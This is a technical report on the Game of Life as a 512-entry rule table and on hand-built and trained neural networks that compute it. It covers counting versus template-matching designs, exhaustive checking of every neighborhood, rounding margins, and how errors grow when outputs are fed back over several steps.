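# Reverse-engineering neural networks trained on the Game of Life, checked against all 512 neighborhoods

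## The Game of Life rule as a table of 512 entries

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At each time step, every cell takes a new state based on the states of the cells around it. The Cambridge mathematician John Horton Conway devised the game, and Martin Gardner introduced it to the public in his *Scientific American* column of October 1970. It has no players, and the starting pattern and the rule determine everything that follows. The rule fits in two lines, but the patterns can be so elaborate that people have built working computers inside the game.

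Researchers also use Life as a test case for neural networks. They train a network to predict the next board from the current one, then try to reverse-engineer it by working out from its weights and internal values what procedure it carries out. Life is convenient for this because the correct rule is known, so researchers can compare their findings with it, and because the rule has few possible inputs. A cell's next state depends on nine cells, each live or dead, which gives 512 possible neighborhoods. A computer can run a small network on all 512 almost instantly, whereas no such complete list of inputs exists for a network that classifies photographs.

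### The rule

Every cell has eight neighbors, four orthogonal and four diagonal. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, divides the rule into survivals, deaths and births. A live cell survives with two or three live neighbors, dies from overpopulation with four or more, and dies from isolation with one or none. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors becomes live. All cells update simultaneously, so each cell's next state depends only on the old board. The usual shorthand for the rule is B3/S23, meaning birth on 3 live neighbors and survival on 2 or 3.

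Let N be the number of live neighbors, from 0 to 8, and let c be the state of the center cell, 1 for live and 0 for dead. Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science* gives a more compact wording of the rule. In these symbols, the center cell keeps its state c if N = 2, is live at the next step if N = 3, and is dead at the next step for any other N. So c matters only when N = 2.

Here is one 3x3 patch of cells, or neighborhood, to work by hand:

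```
0 1 0
0 1 0
0 0 1
```

The center is live, so c = 1. Of the eight cells around it, the top middle and the bottom right are live, so N = 2. A live cell with two live neighbors survives, so the next state is 1. If the center were dead, it would stay dead. If the top left corner were also live, N would be 3 and the next state would be 1 whether the center was live or dead. A fourth live neighbor, in any position, would make N = 4 and the next state 0.

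So adding live neighbors one at a time switches the output on and then off again. Ahmed and Davis (2026), in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics*, identify this rise and fall as the shape a network has to approximate. They describe an output of 1 at N = 2 and N = 3 and 0 everywhere else, which is right for a live center. For a dead center, the output is 1 only at N = 3.

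### Nine bits in, one bit out

Read row by row, the patch above is the nine-digit binary number 010010001, or 145 in decimal. Every neighborhood gets a number from 0 to 511 in this way, and Life assigns each one an output bit. *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks* (Gilpin, 2020) defines the game as a function from the 2^9 = 512 possible nine-bit strings to one bit. The truth table lists all 512 neighborhoods with their outputs, so it contains the entire rule.

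Most tables of this length have no short description. Each entry can be 0 or 1 independently of the others, which allows 2^512 rules, or about 10^154. Gilpin points out that if a rule can be any of these, no network can predict the output for a neighborhood missing from its training data, because the other 511 entries carry no information about it.

In Life, a cell's next state depends only on its current state, c, and its number of live neighbors, N. Packard and Wolfram (1985), in *Two-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, call such rules "outer totalistic" and name Life as an example. Since c has two possible values and N has nine, the 512 neighborhoods fall into 18 count classes, and all members of a class share one output. Eighteen bits therefore specify the whole table, and there are only 2^18 = 262,144 outer-totalistic rules.

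Packard and Wolfram give each of these rules a code number, which is the sum of 2^(2N + c) over the classes whose output is live. Here N is the number of live neighbors and c is the state of the center cell (0 for dead, 1 for live). Life's code is 224, because its live classes are N = 2 with a live center (2^5 = 32), N = 3 with a dead center (2^6 = 64) and N = 3 with a live center (2^7 = 128).

Being outer-totalistic is a much stronger condition than being symmetric. Packard and Wolfram count 2^102 rules that treat rotated and reflected neighborhoods alike, and such a rule could still give different outputs for three live neighbors in a row and three scattered ones. Life is not totalistic, because its output does not depend only on the sum of all nine cells. The sum determines the output except when it is four. In that case, a live center has N = 3 and survives, while a dead center has N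 = 4 and stays dead.

The size of each count class is the number of ways to choose N cells out of eight:

| N | Neighborhoods with a dead center (c = 0) | Next state | Neighborhoods with a live center (c = 1) | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | dead | 1 | dead |
| 1 | 8 | dead | 8 | dead |
| 2 | 28 | dead | 28 | **live** |
| 3 | 56 | **live** | 56 | **live** |
| 4 | 70 | dead | 70 | dead |
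| 5 | 56 | dead | 56 | dead |
| 6 | 28 | dead | 28 | dead |
| 7 | 8 | dead | 8 | dead |
| 8 | 1 | dead | 1 | dead |
| All | 256 | 56 live | 256 | 84 live |

### What a partial score is worth

The table has 56 + 28 + 56 = 140 live outputs, or 27.3% of its entries. *Rule-table structure of life-like cellular automata* (2026) gives the general formula, which adds the class sizes over the birth counts and the survival counts, then divides by 512. This fraction is Langton's parameter, a standard rough measure of how active a rule is. The paper also uses an unweighted version that counts classes instead of neighborhoods, which for Life gives 3 of 18, or 16.7%. This figure is lower because the live classes are larger than average.

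The next state is dead in 372 of the 512 entries, so a network that always outputs "dead" gets 72.7% of the table right. In *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life*, Springer and Kenyon (2020) found that some of their networks collapsed during training into predicting that all cells would be dead, whatever the board.

Less naive procedures score much higher but are still wrong. Suppose a network computes N correctly but ignores the center cell. The 56 neighborhoods with N = 2 form 28 pairs that differ only in the center, and the network must get one member of each pair wrong. It can therefore get at most 484 of 512 right, or 94.5%. If the network instead uses only the total of all nine cells, it can't separate the neighborhoods with a total of four, of which 70 should give "dead" and 56 should give "live". Its best choice for these is "dead", which gives a score of 456 of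 512, or 89.1%. Because a network can score above 90% while missing a whole clause of the rule, it counts as having the rule only if it gets all 512 entries right.

### The rule as two thresholds

There is another way to state the rule, and it suits neural networks better than births and survivals do. A cell is live next exactly when both of these hold:

- the whole patch, center included, contains at least three live cells (N + c ≥ 3);
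- the center has at most three live neighbors (N ≤ 3).

If the center is dead, c = 0 and the conditions become N ≥ 3 and N ≤ 3, so only N = 3 satisfies both, which is the birth rule. If the center is live, the first condition becomes N ≥ 2, so N = 2 and N = 3 satisfy both, which is the survival rule.

This form of the rule handles birth and survival together, using two sums with one threshold on each. The basic parts of a neural network already add up their inputs and apply a threshold, and the weights that Springer and Kenyon set by hand for their smallest Life network follow nearly the same plan.

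### The parts of a network

A convolutional network processes a board with filters. A filter is a set of nine weights, arranged in a 3x3 square, plus one extra number, the bias. At each cell of the board the network multiplies the nine cells of the neighborhood by the nine weights, adds up the products and adds the bias. It uses the same ten numbers at every position. Gilpin gives two filters that extract everything Life requires:

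```
counts neighbors     copies the center
     1 1 1                0 0 0
     1 0 1                0 1 0
     1 1 1                0 0 0
```

With a bias of zero, the left filter outputs N and the right one outputs c. On the example patch, they output 2 and 1. The outputs of one filter over the whole board form a channel, which is a new board with numbers in place of live and dead cells.

A filter is usually followed by a ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Together, the bias and the ReLU act as a threshold. With a bias of -2, the neighbor-counting filter outputs N - 2, which the ReLU turns into 0 for N = 0, 1 and 2, 1 for N = 3, 2 for N = 4, and so on. The network needs a ReLU or another nonlinear function because without one, any stack of layers reduces to a single weighted sum, and a weighted sum that grows when N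 goes from 2 to 3 also grows when N goes from 3 to 4.

A 1x1 layer combines only the channels at one cell, again with weights and a bias. If one channel has the value ReLU(N - 2) and another has ReLU(N - 3), a 1x1 layer with weights 1 and -2 computes ReLU(N - 2) - 2·ReLU(N - 3), which is 1 at N = 3, 0 at N = 4, and negative from N = 5 on. A further ReLU sets the negative values to 0, so the result is 1 at N = 3 and 0 for every other count, which is the birth condition. Because 1x1 layers bring in no new cells, a network with a single 3x3 layer followed only by 1x1 layers computes each output from nine cells, so 512 inputs are enough to cover every board.

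The last step is often a sigmoid, the function 1/(1 + e^(-z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. It gives about 0.007 at z = -5, exactly 0.5 at z = 0 and about 0.993 at z = 5. Ahmed and Davis use a cutoff of 0.5, so an output above 0.5 means "live" and one below it means "dead".

The weights can be trained by gradient descent instead of chosen by hand. They start out random. The network receives a board and makes a prediction p for each cell, and a loss function measures how far the predictions are from the true next board. Springer and Kenyon used binary cross-entropy, which is -log p for a cell that should be live and -log(1 - p) for one that should be dead, so a confident mistake adds a lot to the loss. The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes with each weight. Training uses it to shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then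 repeats with new boards. Springer and Kenyon trained each network on a million random 32 by 32 boards, eight at a time, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight.

The loss depends only on the outputs. Nothing in this procedure mentions N, and nothing rewards a network for computing it.

### Counting or matching

Suppose, then, that a trained network gets all 512 entries right. Does it do so by counting neighbors and applying thresholds?

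A network can classify all 512 neighborhoods correctly without counting neighbors. Gilpin asked whether his trained networks match entire input patterns or learn features such as neighbor counts, and he showed that pattern matching is possible. A wide enough network can devote one filter to each of the 140 live neighborhoods, with weights that give a positive output only for that neighborhood, and output "live" whenever any of the 140 filters is positive. This network is effectively a lookup table. It scores 512 out of 512, and so does a network that computes the two sums and their thresholds. Testing their live-or-dead answers can't distinguish the two networks, because they agree on every possible input.

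A network can also fall between these extremes. Gilpin notes that a network for Life need not distinguish N = 0 from N = 1, since both lead to a dead cell, and his hand-designed version only separates fewer than two, two, three, and four or more live neighbors. A trained network might be even less exact, for instance by weighting corner neighbors slightly more than side neighbors in one filter and compensating in another. Whether such a network is "counting" depends on how the term is defined.

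Under a strict definition, a unit computes N, the number of live neighbors, only if it has the same value on all 112 neighborhoods with three live neighbors, wherever those neighbors sit and whatever the center is, and likewise for each other value of N. Because there are only 512 inputs, a researcher can check every one instead of estimating from a sample. Showing that the network uses the count is harder, because a unit could compute N without influencing the output. To test this, a researcher has to change the unit's value and see whether the output changes.

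## Small networks built by hand to compute the rule

Several researchers have chosen weights by hand for small networks that get all 512 neighborhoods right. Each weight has a known purpose, so a reader can follow the whole calculation with pencil and paper, which is rarely possible with a trained network. The designs also suggest how many different ways a trained network with a perfect score might compute the rule.

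Testing eight count classes is enough to check whether a design here is correct. These are the classes with N from 1 to 4 and either a dead or a live center. The correct output changes between live and dead only within this range, and any network below that correctly gives "dead" at N = 1 and N = 4 also gives "dead" at N = 0 and at N = 5 to 8.

### Two filters and a subtraction

The minimal network of Springer and Kenyon has two 3x3 filters, one 1x1 filter and an output unit. These are the weights of its 3x3 filters:

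```
first filter, bias -3       second filter, bias -2
    1    1    1                  1  1  1
    1   0.1   1                  1  1  1
    1    1    1                  1  1  1
```

After the ReLU, the two channels hold

- u1 = ReLU(N + 0.1c - 3)
- u2 = ReLU(N + c - 2)

and the 1x1 filter computes h = ReLU(u2 - 10·u1). The second filter switches on when the whole patch contains at least three live cells, which is the lower of the two thresholds in the rule. The first filter switches on when there are too many neighbors, and its weight of -10 then cancels everything the second filter contributed.

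| N | c | u1 | u2 | u2 - 10·u1 | h | Next state in Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | live |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | live |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | live |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | -8 | 0 | dead |
| 4 | 1 | 1.1 | 3 | -8 | 0 | dead |

When N is at least 3, both filters have nonnegative sums, so u2 - 10·u1 equals (N + c - 2) - 10(N + 0.1c - 3). This simplifies to 28 - 9N, which doesn't depend on the center cell c. The expression is 1 at N = 3, -8 at N = 4, and lower for larger N.

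The first filter adds a tenth of the center cell's value to its count of the eight neighbors, and the second counts all nine cells equally. A textbook design would instead use one filter to count the neighbors and another to read the center. Because no hidden unit here holds the neighbor count N or the center state c alone, a researcher looking for a "center-cell unit" would not find one, although the network handles the center correctly on every input.

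The network would classify every neighborhood correctly without the center weight of 0.1 in the first filter. If that weight were zero, h would be 2 instead of 1 for a live cell with three live neighbors, and 2 still means "live". But Springer and Kenyon also stack n copies of the two hidden layers to predict n steps ahead, using 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 parameters, and the next copy would count a cell with value 2 as two live cells. Other weights would also work. For any k of at least 2, a center weight of 1/k in the first filter and a weight of -k in the 1x1 layer give the same values of h. For example, k = 2 gives weights of 1/2 and -2.

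The output unit computes sigmoid(40h - 20), which is within a few billionths of 0 or 1. Springer and Kenyon include it as a convenience for training and say it does no meaningful computation.

They also claim that no network of this kind with fewer layers or filters can compute Life. A single 3x3 filter with one unit in each later layer fails because ReLU and sigmoid never decrease as their input increases, so the final answer can only be a single cutoff on one weighted sum. When the center cell is dead, bringing a neighbor to life must switch the output on if two other neighbors are live, but off if three others are. That neighbor's weight would have to push toward both "live" and "dead", which is impossible with a single cutoff.

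In a footnote, Springer and Kenyon describe a smaller network that a reviewer suggested. A single filter counts live neighbors, and a custom activation function turns the count into 0 for two neighbors, 1 for three and -1 for anything else. The network adds the center cell's own state to this and outputs "live" if the total is positive. This works, but it needs an unusual activation function and a connection that carries the input around the filter, so Springer and Kenyon call their own design minimal only among ordinary feedforward ReLU networks.

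### Five filters and two detectors

Gilpin's hand-built network does contain the textbook features, because it uses the two filters shown in the first section. The center-copying filter appears once, and the neighbor-counting filter appears four times, with biases of -1, -2, -3 and -4. The outputs of these four copies are a1 = ReLU(N - 1), a2 = ReLU(N - 2), and so on up to a4. Gilpin uses several copies because each ReLU can change slope at only one count.

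Two 1x1 filters then read these five channels:

- p = ReLU(4/3·a2 - 8/3·a3 - 1/3·a4 - 1/3)
- q = ReLU(3/2·c + 5/4·a1 - 5·a2 - 1/4·a3 - 1/4·a4 - 7/4)

The network outputs p + q. The table's p and q columns give the sums before the ReLU, so a negative entry adds nothing to the output.

| N | c | a1, a2, a3, a4 | Sum for p | Sum for q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | -0.33 | -1.75 | 0 |
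| 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | -0.33 | -0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | -0.33 | -0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | -0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | -4.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | -2.75 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | -0.33 | -8.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3, 2, 1, 0 | -0.33 | -6.75 | 0 |

Unit p detects three live neighbors, whether the center is live or dead, and unit q detects two live neighbors around a live center. These are the only two ways for a cell to be live at the next step.

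The minimal network has no such division. A live cell with two live neighbors and a dead cell with three both give u1 = 0 and u2 = 1 in its first layer, so the network processes this survival and this birth identically from then on. Gilpin's network represents the two cases differently until the last addition. Only inspecting the hidden values, or swapping them between inputs, would reveal this difference between the networks.

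Gilpin's network has 64 weights and biases, some of which are unnecessary. The channel a4 stays at zero until N = 5, and by then the sums for p and q are negative even without it, so deleting its filter would still leave all 512 entries correct. A hidden unit can therefore compute an exact function of the neighbor count that the network doesn't need.

### Two smooth steps

A third design comes from Bibin and Dereventsov (2024), in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning*. They leave out the output unit, which brings the total to 23 parameters, and in the first layer they replace ReLU with tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from -1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0. The eight neighbor weights are again all 1, and the network computes

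- t1 = tanh(N + 0.6c - 2.4)
- t2 = tanh(N + 0.4c - 3.6)
- output = ReLU(2·t1 - 2·t2 - 1)

When the center cell is dead, t1 crosses from negative to positive at N = 2.4 and t2 at N = 3.6. At N = 3, t1 is positive and t2 is still negative, so their difference is large. When N is far below or far above 3, t1 and t2 are nearly equal, so subtracting them leaves almost nothing except the bias of -1.

Bibin and Dereventsov print the result before the final ReLU for all 18 count classes. These are the values for the decisive ones:

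| N | Dead center | Live center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | -0.7926 | -0.3766 |
| 2 | 0.0834 | **1.0621** |
| 3 | **1.1482** | **1.0621** |
| 4 | 0.0834 | -0.3766 |

The three live classes, in bold, all come out slightly above 1. A dead cell with two or four live neighbors comes out at 0.0834, which the final ReLU does not remove because it is positive. With a cutoff of 0.5, the network classifies all 512 neighborhoods correctly. With a cutoff of zero, it would wrongly give "live" for 98 of them, 28 with two live neighbors and 70 with four. The cutoff is therefore part of the design, though it is not one of the 23 parameters. Bibin and Dereventsov acknowledge that the network doesn't reach zero loss, and they report that it is easier to train than their ReLU version.

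Bibin and Dereventsov state the rule correctly in an equation, with the same two thresholds as in the first section, but their verbal description of the ReLU version mistakenly requires "at least 2 living cells" in the patch instead of three. A network that followed this description would wrongly keep a live cell with one live neighbor alive (8 neighborhoods) and bring a dead cell with two live neighbors to life (28 neighborhoods). It would score 476 out of 512, or 93.0%.

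### One sum instead of two

The networks so far use at least two different sums of the cells. One sum is enough if the center gets half the weight of a neighbor. Let

x = N + c/2.

Since N is a whole number and c/2 is either 0 or 1/2, each of the 18 count classes has its own value of x, from 0 to 8.5 in steps of 0.5. The live classes are N = 2 with a live center (x = 2.5), N = 3 with a dead center (x = 3) and N = 3 with a live center (x = 3.5). These values are consecutive, and the classes on either side, at x = 2 and x = 4, are dead. So a cell is live at the next step exactly when x is between 2.5 and 3.5, inclusive.

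This variable appears in the cellular automata literature under other names. The code in MathWorld's *Game of Life* gives each neighbor a weight of 2 and the center a weight of 1, and so computes 2N + c, which is twice x. The same sum is the exponent in Packard and Wolfram's code number, where Life's three live classes have exponents 5, 6 and 7.

Chan (2018), in *Lenia*, describes a continuous relative of Life and recovers Life as a special case. Chan gives the center half weight and divides the sum by the total weight, which is 8.5 for this patch. A cell grows if the result is within 0.07 of 0.35, and shrinks otherwise. The live classes come out at 0.294, 0.353 and 0.412, all inside the window from 0.28 to 0.42, while x = 2 gives 0.235 and x = 4 gives 0.471. (The paper sets the kernel radius to 1, which puts the neighbors outside the ring where the kernel is nonzero. A radius of 2 gives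 the intended weights.)

The neural networks in the rest of this subsection are original to this report, so they come with the numbers needed to check them.

The simplest network uses one filter with neighbor weights of 1, a center weight of 0.5 and a bias of -3. The filter outputs x - 3, where x is the number of live neighbors, plus 0.5 if the center cell is alive. The center cell is alive in the next generation exactly when x is from 2.5 to 3.5. In those cases (x - 3)² is at most 0.25, and in all others it is at least 1, so 0.5 - (x - 3)² is positive exactly when the cell will be alive.

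Ahmed and Davis train networks whose activation functions can both increase and decrease. They chose such functions because ReLU never decreases, whereas Life's rule depends on whether the number of live neighbors falls within an interval. One variant squares each hidden value. Another, PolyKAN, has 34 parameters and gives each of its three hidden channels its own second-degree polynomial with three trainable coefficients. Both variants learn Life far more reliably than ReLU networks of the same architecture.

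ReLU units can do the same job in pairs. ReLU(x - 3) measures how far x is above 3, and ReLU(3 - x) measures how far it is below 3. One of the two is always zero, so their sum is the distance between x and 3. Give both a weight of -4 in the next layer, with a bias of 3, and the result is

z = 3 - 4·ReLU(x - 3) - 4·ReLU(3 - x).

| N | c | x | Distance from 3 | z | 0.5 - (x - 3)² | Next state in Life |
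|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | -5 | -3.5 | dead |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | -3 | -1.75 | dead |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | -1 | -0.5 | dead |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | live |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.5 | live |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | live |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | -1 | -0.5 | dead |
| 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 1.5 | -3 | -1.75 | dead |

Outside these rows x is further from 3, so z is lower still.

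These weights fit the 25-parameter architecture of Springer and Kenyon. The first 3x3 filter has neighbor weights of 1, a center weight of 0.5 and a bias of -3, and the second has the same numbers with the signs reversed. The 1x1 filter has two weights of -4 and a bias of 3. Its ReLU outputs 1 or 3 for neighborhoods that produce a live cell and 0 for the others, so the original output unit works unchanged.

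Copies of the network can be stacked to compute several steps if the hidden layers output exactly 0 or 1. Changing the biases achieves this. The expression 1 - 2·ReLU(x - 3.5) - 2·ReLU(2.5 - x) is 1 from x = 2.5 to x = 3.5, 0 at x = 2 and x = 4, and negative further out. The same architecture therefore has at least three sets of weights, including Springer and Kenyon's own, that implement Life in recognizably different ways.

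A network that uses a single variable can also have fewer parameters. One 3x3 filter outputs x, which is never negative, so its ReLU leaves it unchanged. Two 1x1 units compute ReLU(x - 3) and ReLU(3 - x), and the output unit combines them into z and applies the sigmoid. This takes 10 + 4 + 3 = 17 parameters. The network has the same number of layers and total filters as Springer and Kenyon's, so it is consistent with their claim about layers and filters, but it shows that theirs does not have the fewest parameters. Bibin and Dereventsov write that anything smaller than their 23-parameter design would need residual connections, unconventional layers or unconventional activation functions. The 17-parameter network needs none of these, though it has one more layer than theirs.

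The center weight w can be any value strictly between 0 and 1, not just one half. The live classes are then at 2 + w, 3 and 3 + w, with no dead class among them. At w = 0 the network ignores the center, and at w = 1 it uses only the total of all nine cells, so the limits from the first section apply (94.5% and 89.1% of the table, respectively). A weight of one half leaves equal gaps between the live classes and the nearest dead class on either side.

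The tanh network is close to this design. Its center weights of 0.6 and 0.4 average one half, and the midpoint between its two steps is at x = 3 whether the center is dead or live. Its printed values are therefore symmetric. For a dead center, the value is 0.0834 at both N = 2 and N = 4.

Most rules do not allow this shortcut. If Life also had births on six neighbors, it would have a second live stretch at x = 6, and a single window couldn't cover both. Only 171 of the 262,144 outer-totalistic rules have live classes that form one unbroken run in x.

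### Networks that never count

The pattern-matching network from the first section is at the opposite extreme. Gilpin's recipe for its 3x3 filters, or templates, works for any rule table, whether or not the output depends on the neighbor count. A template has a weight of 1 for each live cell in its neighborhood, a large negative weight for each dead cell, and a bias of -(L - 1), where L is the number of live cells.

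Take the example patch from the first section, with live cells at the top middle, center and bottom right. With -100 as the large negative weight, its template is

```
-100    1   -100
-100    1   -100        bias -2
-100  -100    1
```

On the patch itself, the filter computes 1 + 1 + 1 - 2 = 1. If any of the three live cells is missing, the sum is 0 or less. Each extra live cell adds -100. After the ReLU, the filter therefore outputs 1 on this patch and 0 on the other 511 neighborhoods.

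The network has one template for each of the 140 live neighborhoods, which gives it 1,400 parameters in its 3x3 filters, plus an output unit that adds up the 140 channels. At most one template matches any neighborhood, so the output is exactly 1 or 0. Moving one of the two live neighbors in the example to another position switches this template off and a different one on, although N, c and the output stay the same.

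Gilpin also describes a design that spreads the matching over several layers. The first layer splits the patch, read row by row, into its first five cells and its last four, and has one template for each possible arrangement of each part. This takes 2^5 + 2^4 = 48 filters, and every neighborhood switches on exactly two of them. For the example patch, these are the templates for 01001 and 0001.

Later 1x1 layers merge activation patterns that lead to the same output. Gilpin compares this to a binary search, with 512 distinct patterns becoming 256, then 128, and so on, until one is left for "live" and one for "dead".

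The layers need not merge patches by neighbor count. A patch with no live neighbors and a patch with eight both lead to a dead cell, so a layer can give them the same pattern while still giving different patterns to two patches that each have one live neighbor. Many designs are possible between full template matching and a search through many layers, and Gilpin expects trained networks to find still other representations.

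### Counting and thresholding as three claims

The claim that a network "counts neighbors and applies thresholds" combines three separate claims about its inside:

1. In each 3x3 filter, the eight neighbor weights are equal.
2. Each hidden unit has a single value for each count class, so its value depends only on N and c.
3. The network separates live from dead by cutoffs on a sum of live cells, and the cutoffs fall between the right counts.

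Equal weights guarantee that hidden values depend only on N and c, because the first layer then passes on nothing else, but unequal weights can also produce such values. For example, a filter with unequal weights and a very negative bias might be positive only when all nine cells are live. No other neighborhood has the same N and c, so the filter's value still depends only on those two numbers.

A network can also count perfectly but have its cutoffs in the wrong place. If the window on x is centered on 4 instead of 3, the first two claims still hold, but cells are born with four live neighbors and survive with three or four. A perfect score on the table rules out this error.

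A network can get a perfect score even if it counts neighbors slightly unevenly. In the single-variable ReLU network, z changes sign at x = 2.25 and x = 3.75, a quarter of a unit from the nearest classes. Each of the eight neighbor weights could be off by as much as 0.06 in either direction and the network would still get all 512 neighborhoods right, since four live neighbors would shift the sum by at most 0.24. Its weights would be unequal and its hidden values would vary within a count class, so the first two claims would be false but the third would still be true. Most people would still say that this network counts neighbors, which is a reason to report how large the variation is as well as whether it exists.

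All three claims are false of the template network's first layer, where each filter treats one arrangement differently from every other arrangement with the same N and c. The network's final output depends only on N and c, but so does the output of any network that gives exactly 1 for "live" and 0 for "dead" and matches the whole table. The second claim is therefore not very informative unless it specifies the layer.

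The third claim has a similar complication, because a cutoff may not sit where a single unit switches on. In Springer and Kenyon's network, the filter that detects too many neighbors is already slightly active, at 0.1, for a live cell with three live neighbors, even though that cell survives. In the version of the single-variable network where both biases have magnitude 3, the two ReLUs switch over at x = 3, in the middle of the live range, and the actual cutoffs arise only in the next layer. A researcher who looked only at where the first-layer units turn on would put the thresholds of both networks in the wrong place.

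## Checking a network on every neighborhood

Before asking how a Life network works inside, a researcher can check its outputs against the whole table. This exhaustive check goes as follows:

1. Write each number from 0 to 511 as nine binary digits and arrange them, row by row, in a 3x3 square.
2. Count N and c in the square and work out the correct next state.
3. Run the network on the square without padding, so that it returns a single output.
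4. Read the output as "live" if it is above the cutoff and "dead" if it is below. Treat an output exactly on the cutoff as an error.
5. Compare this answer with the correct one, and tally any error under the count class of the neighborhood.
6. Note the margin, which is the distance between the output and the cutoff, and keep the smallest one.

The tanh network of Bibin and Dereventsov passes with a cutoff of 0.5. Its smallest margin is 0.4166, for dead cells with two or four live neighbors, where the output is 0.0834. The lowest output for a cell that should be alive in the next step is 1.0621, so a cutoff of 0.573, halfway between the two outputs, would raise the smallest margin to 0.489. However, a researcher should choose the cutoff before counting errors, because otherwise it becomes another parameter fitted to the table.

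One neighborhood per count class was enough for the hand-built counting networks, which treat all eight neighbors alike. A trained network might treat them differently, so each arrangement needs its own test. Bibin and Dereventsov left most neighborhoods out of their hand-designed training board as redundant, and called covering all of them "hardly feasible". Covering them all is easy in a check, because the 512 three-by-three neighborhoods fit in 16 rows of 32 on a board of 48 by 96 cells.

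In *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025) trained a network of logic gates on a grid containing all 512 neighborhoods. They noted that a network that gets every one right has learned the complete rule. During training, each gate is a blend of 16 logical operations, but afterwards it carries out only the most probable one. The blended and final networks can give different answers, so the check has to use the final network.

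### Why 512 neighborhoods cover every board

A network with one 3x3 layer followed by 1x1 layers computes each output from nine cells, in the same way at every position. Those nine cells always form one of the 512 neighborhoods in the check, so a network that passes makes no mistakes on any size of board, if a few conditions hold.

Checking 512 neighborhoods is enough only if the network uses the same weights for every cell. A network with separate weights for each cell of a 32 by 32 board computes 1,024 separate functions, so a full check takes 524,288 runs, and passing it wouldn't show that the network works on larger boards. Even with shared weights, some layers make the 512 checks insufficient. For example, if a layer rescales each channel by its average over the current board, a cell's output depends on cells outside its neighborhood.

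Cells on the edge of the board are missing some neighbors, and a corner cell has only three. The network fills in the missing neighbors, which is called padding, and the argument still holds if the padding represents real cells. Springer and Kenyon count every cell outside the board as dead, which matches padding with zeros. Ahmed and Davis use a board that wraps around, with circular padding that copies cells from the opposite edge. In both cases, every edge cell has one of the 512 neighborhoods.

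Padding with zeros would be wrong for a network that represents dead cells as -1, because a zero would be neither live nor dead. It would also be wrong for a board that wraps around. In either case, a network with a perfect table could make mistakes, but only on the 124 edge cells of a 32 by 32 board.

The last condition concerns rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, compared five ways of computing a convolution in the software library PyTorch and found different rounding errors. They then searched for images extremely close to the cutoff, where a tiny error changes the answer, and constructed some that a network misclassified even though a verification program had declared this impossible.

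Life has only 512 neighborhoods, so nobody can search beyond them for such inputs. But software may use one routine for a 3x3 square and another for a large board, so the margins still have to exceed the rounding error. This is usually easy. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, adding nine weights and a bias whose absolute values total 12 produces an error of at most about 0.000006. The tanh network's margin of 0.4166 is tens of thousands of times larger. But a trained network whose smallest margin is 0.000001 might pass on one machine and fail on another.

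Jia and Rinard later used enumeration as a verification method in its own right. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021), they studied networks that replace a large lookup table in a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. They rounded the sensor readings to a grid, which left 860,672 possible inputs, and ran the network on all of them. They point out that the result is exact, with no allowance for floating-point error, if the enumeration uses the same implementation as the deployed network. In Life the inputs are already discrete, so the rounding step is unnecessary.

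### Running a network on its own output

The check covers a single step. To simulate more steps, a program feeds the network's output back in as the next board. If the program first uses the cutoff to round every cell to 0 or 1, the result is an ordinary Life board, so the 512 tests still apply and the network stays correct for any number of steps. If it feeds back the unrounded outputs, the cells hold other numbers, which the tests don't cover.

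The tanh network shows how quickly this can go wrong. The block, a 2x2 square of live cells, never changes in Life, because each of its cells has three live neighbors and no dead cell nearby has more than two. Here is what the network does to a block when nothing rounds its outputs:

```
start            after one step              after two steps
0  0  0  0       0     0.08  0.08  0         0     0.59  0.59  0
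0  1  1  0       0.08  1.06  1.06  0.08      0.59  0.22  0.22  0.59
0  1  1  0       0.08  1.06  1.06  0.08      0.59  0.22  0.22  0.59
0  0  0  0       0     0.08  0.08  0         0     0.59  0.59  0
```

After the first step, each cell of the block has three neighbors at 1.06 and four at 0.08. Its neighbors add up to 3.52 instead of 3, about halfway to the 4 that counts as overcrowding. After the second step, a cutoff of 0.5 classifies the whole block as dead and the eight cells along its sides as live. If the outputs are rounded after each step, the same network preserves the block forever.

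Bibin and Dereventsov's recursive network computes two steps by feeding its unrounded output back in as input. The tanh weights they give for one step would therefore fail in this network, although training can find other tanh weights that work for two steps.

Rounding errors can still grow when a network's outputs are designed to be exactly 0 or 1. In Springer and Kenyon's minimal network, a live cell with three or more live neighbors has h = 28 - 9N. Suppose rounding error has turned each cell of a block into 1.000001. Then N is 3.000003 and h is 0.999973, so the error is now 27 times as large. If h is fed back as the next input, the error keeps growing at a similar rate, and the four cells drop to zero at the fifth step. Feeding back the output of the final sigmoid instead prevents this, because the sigmoid is almost flat at both of the values it receives.

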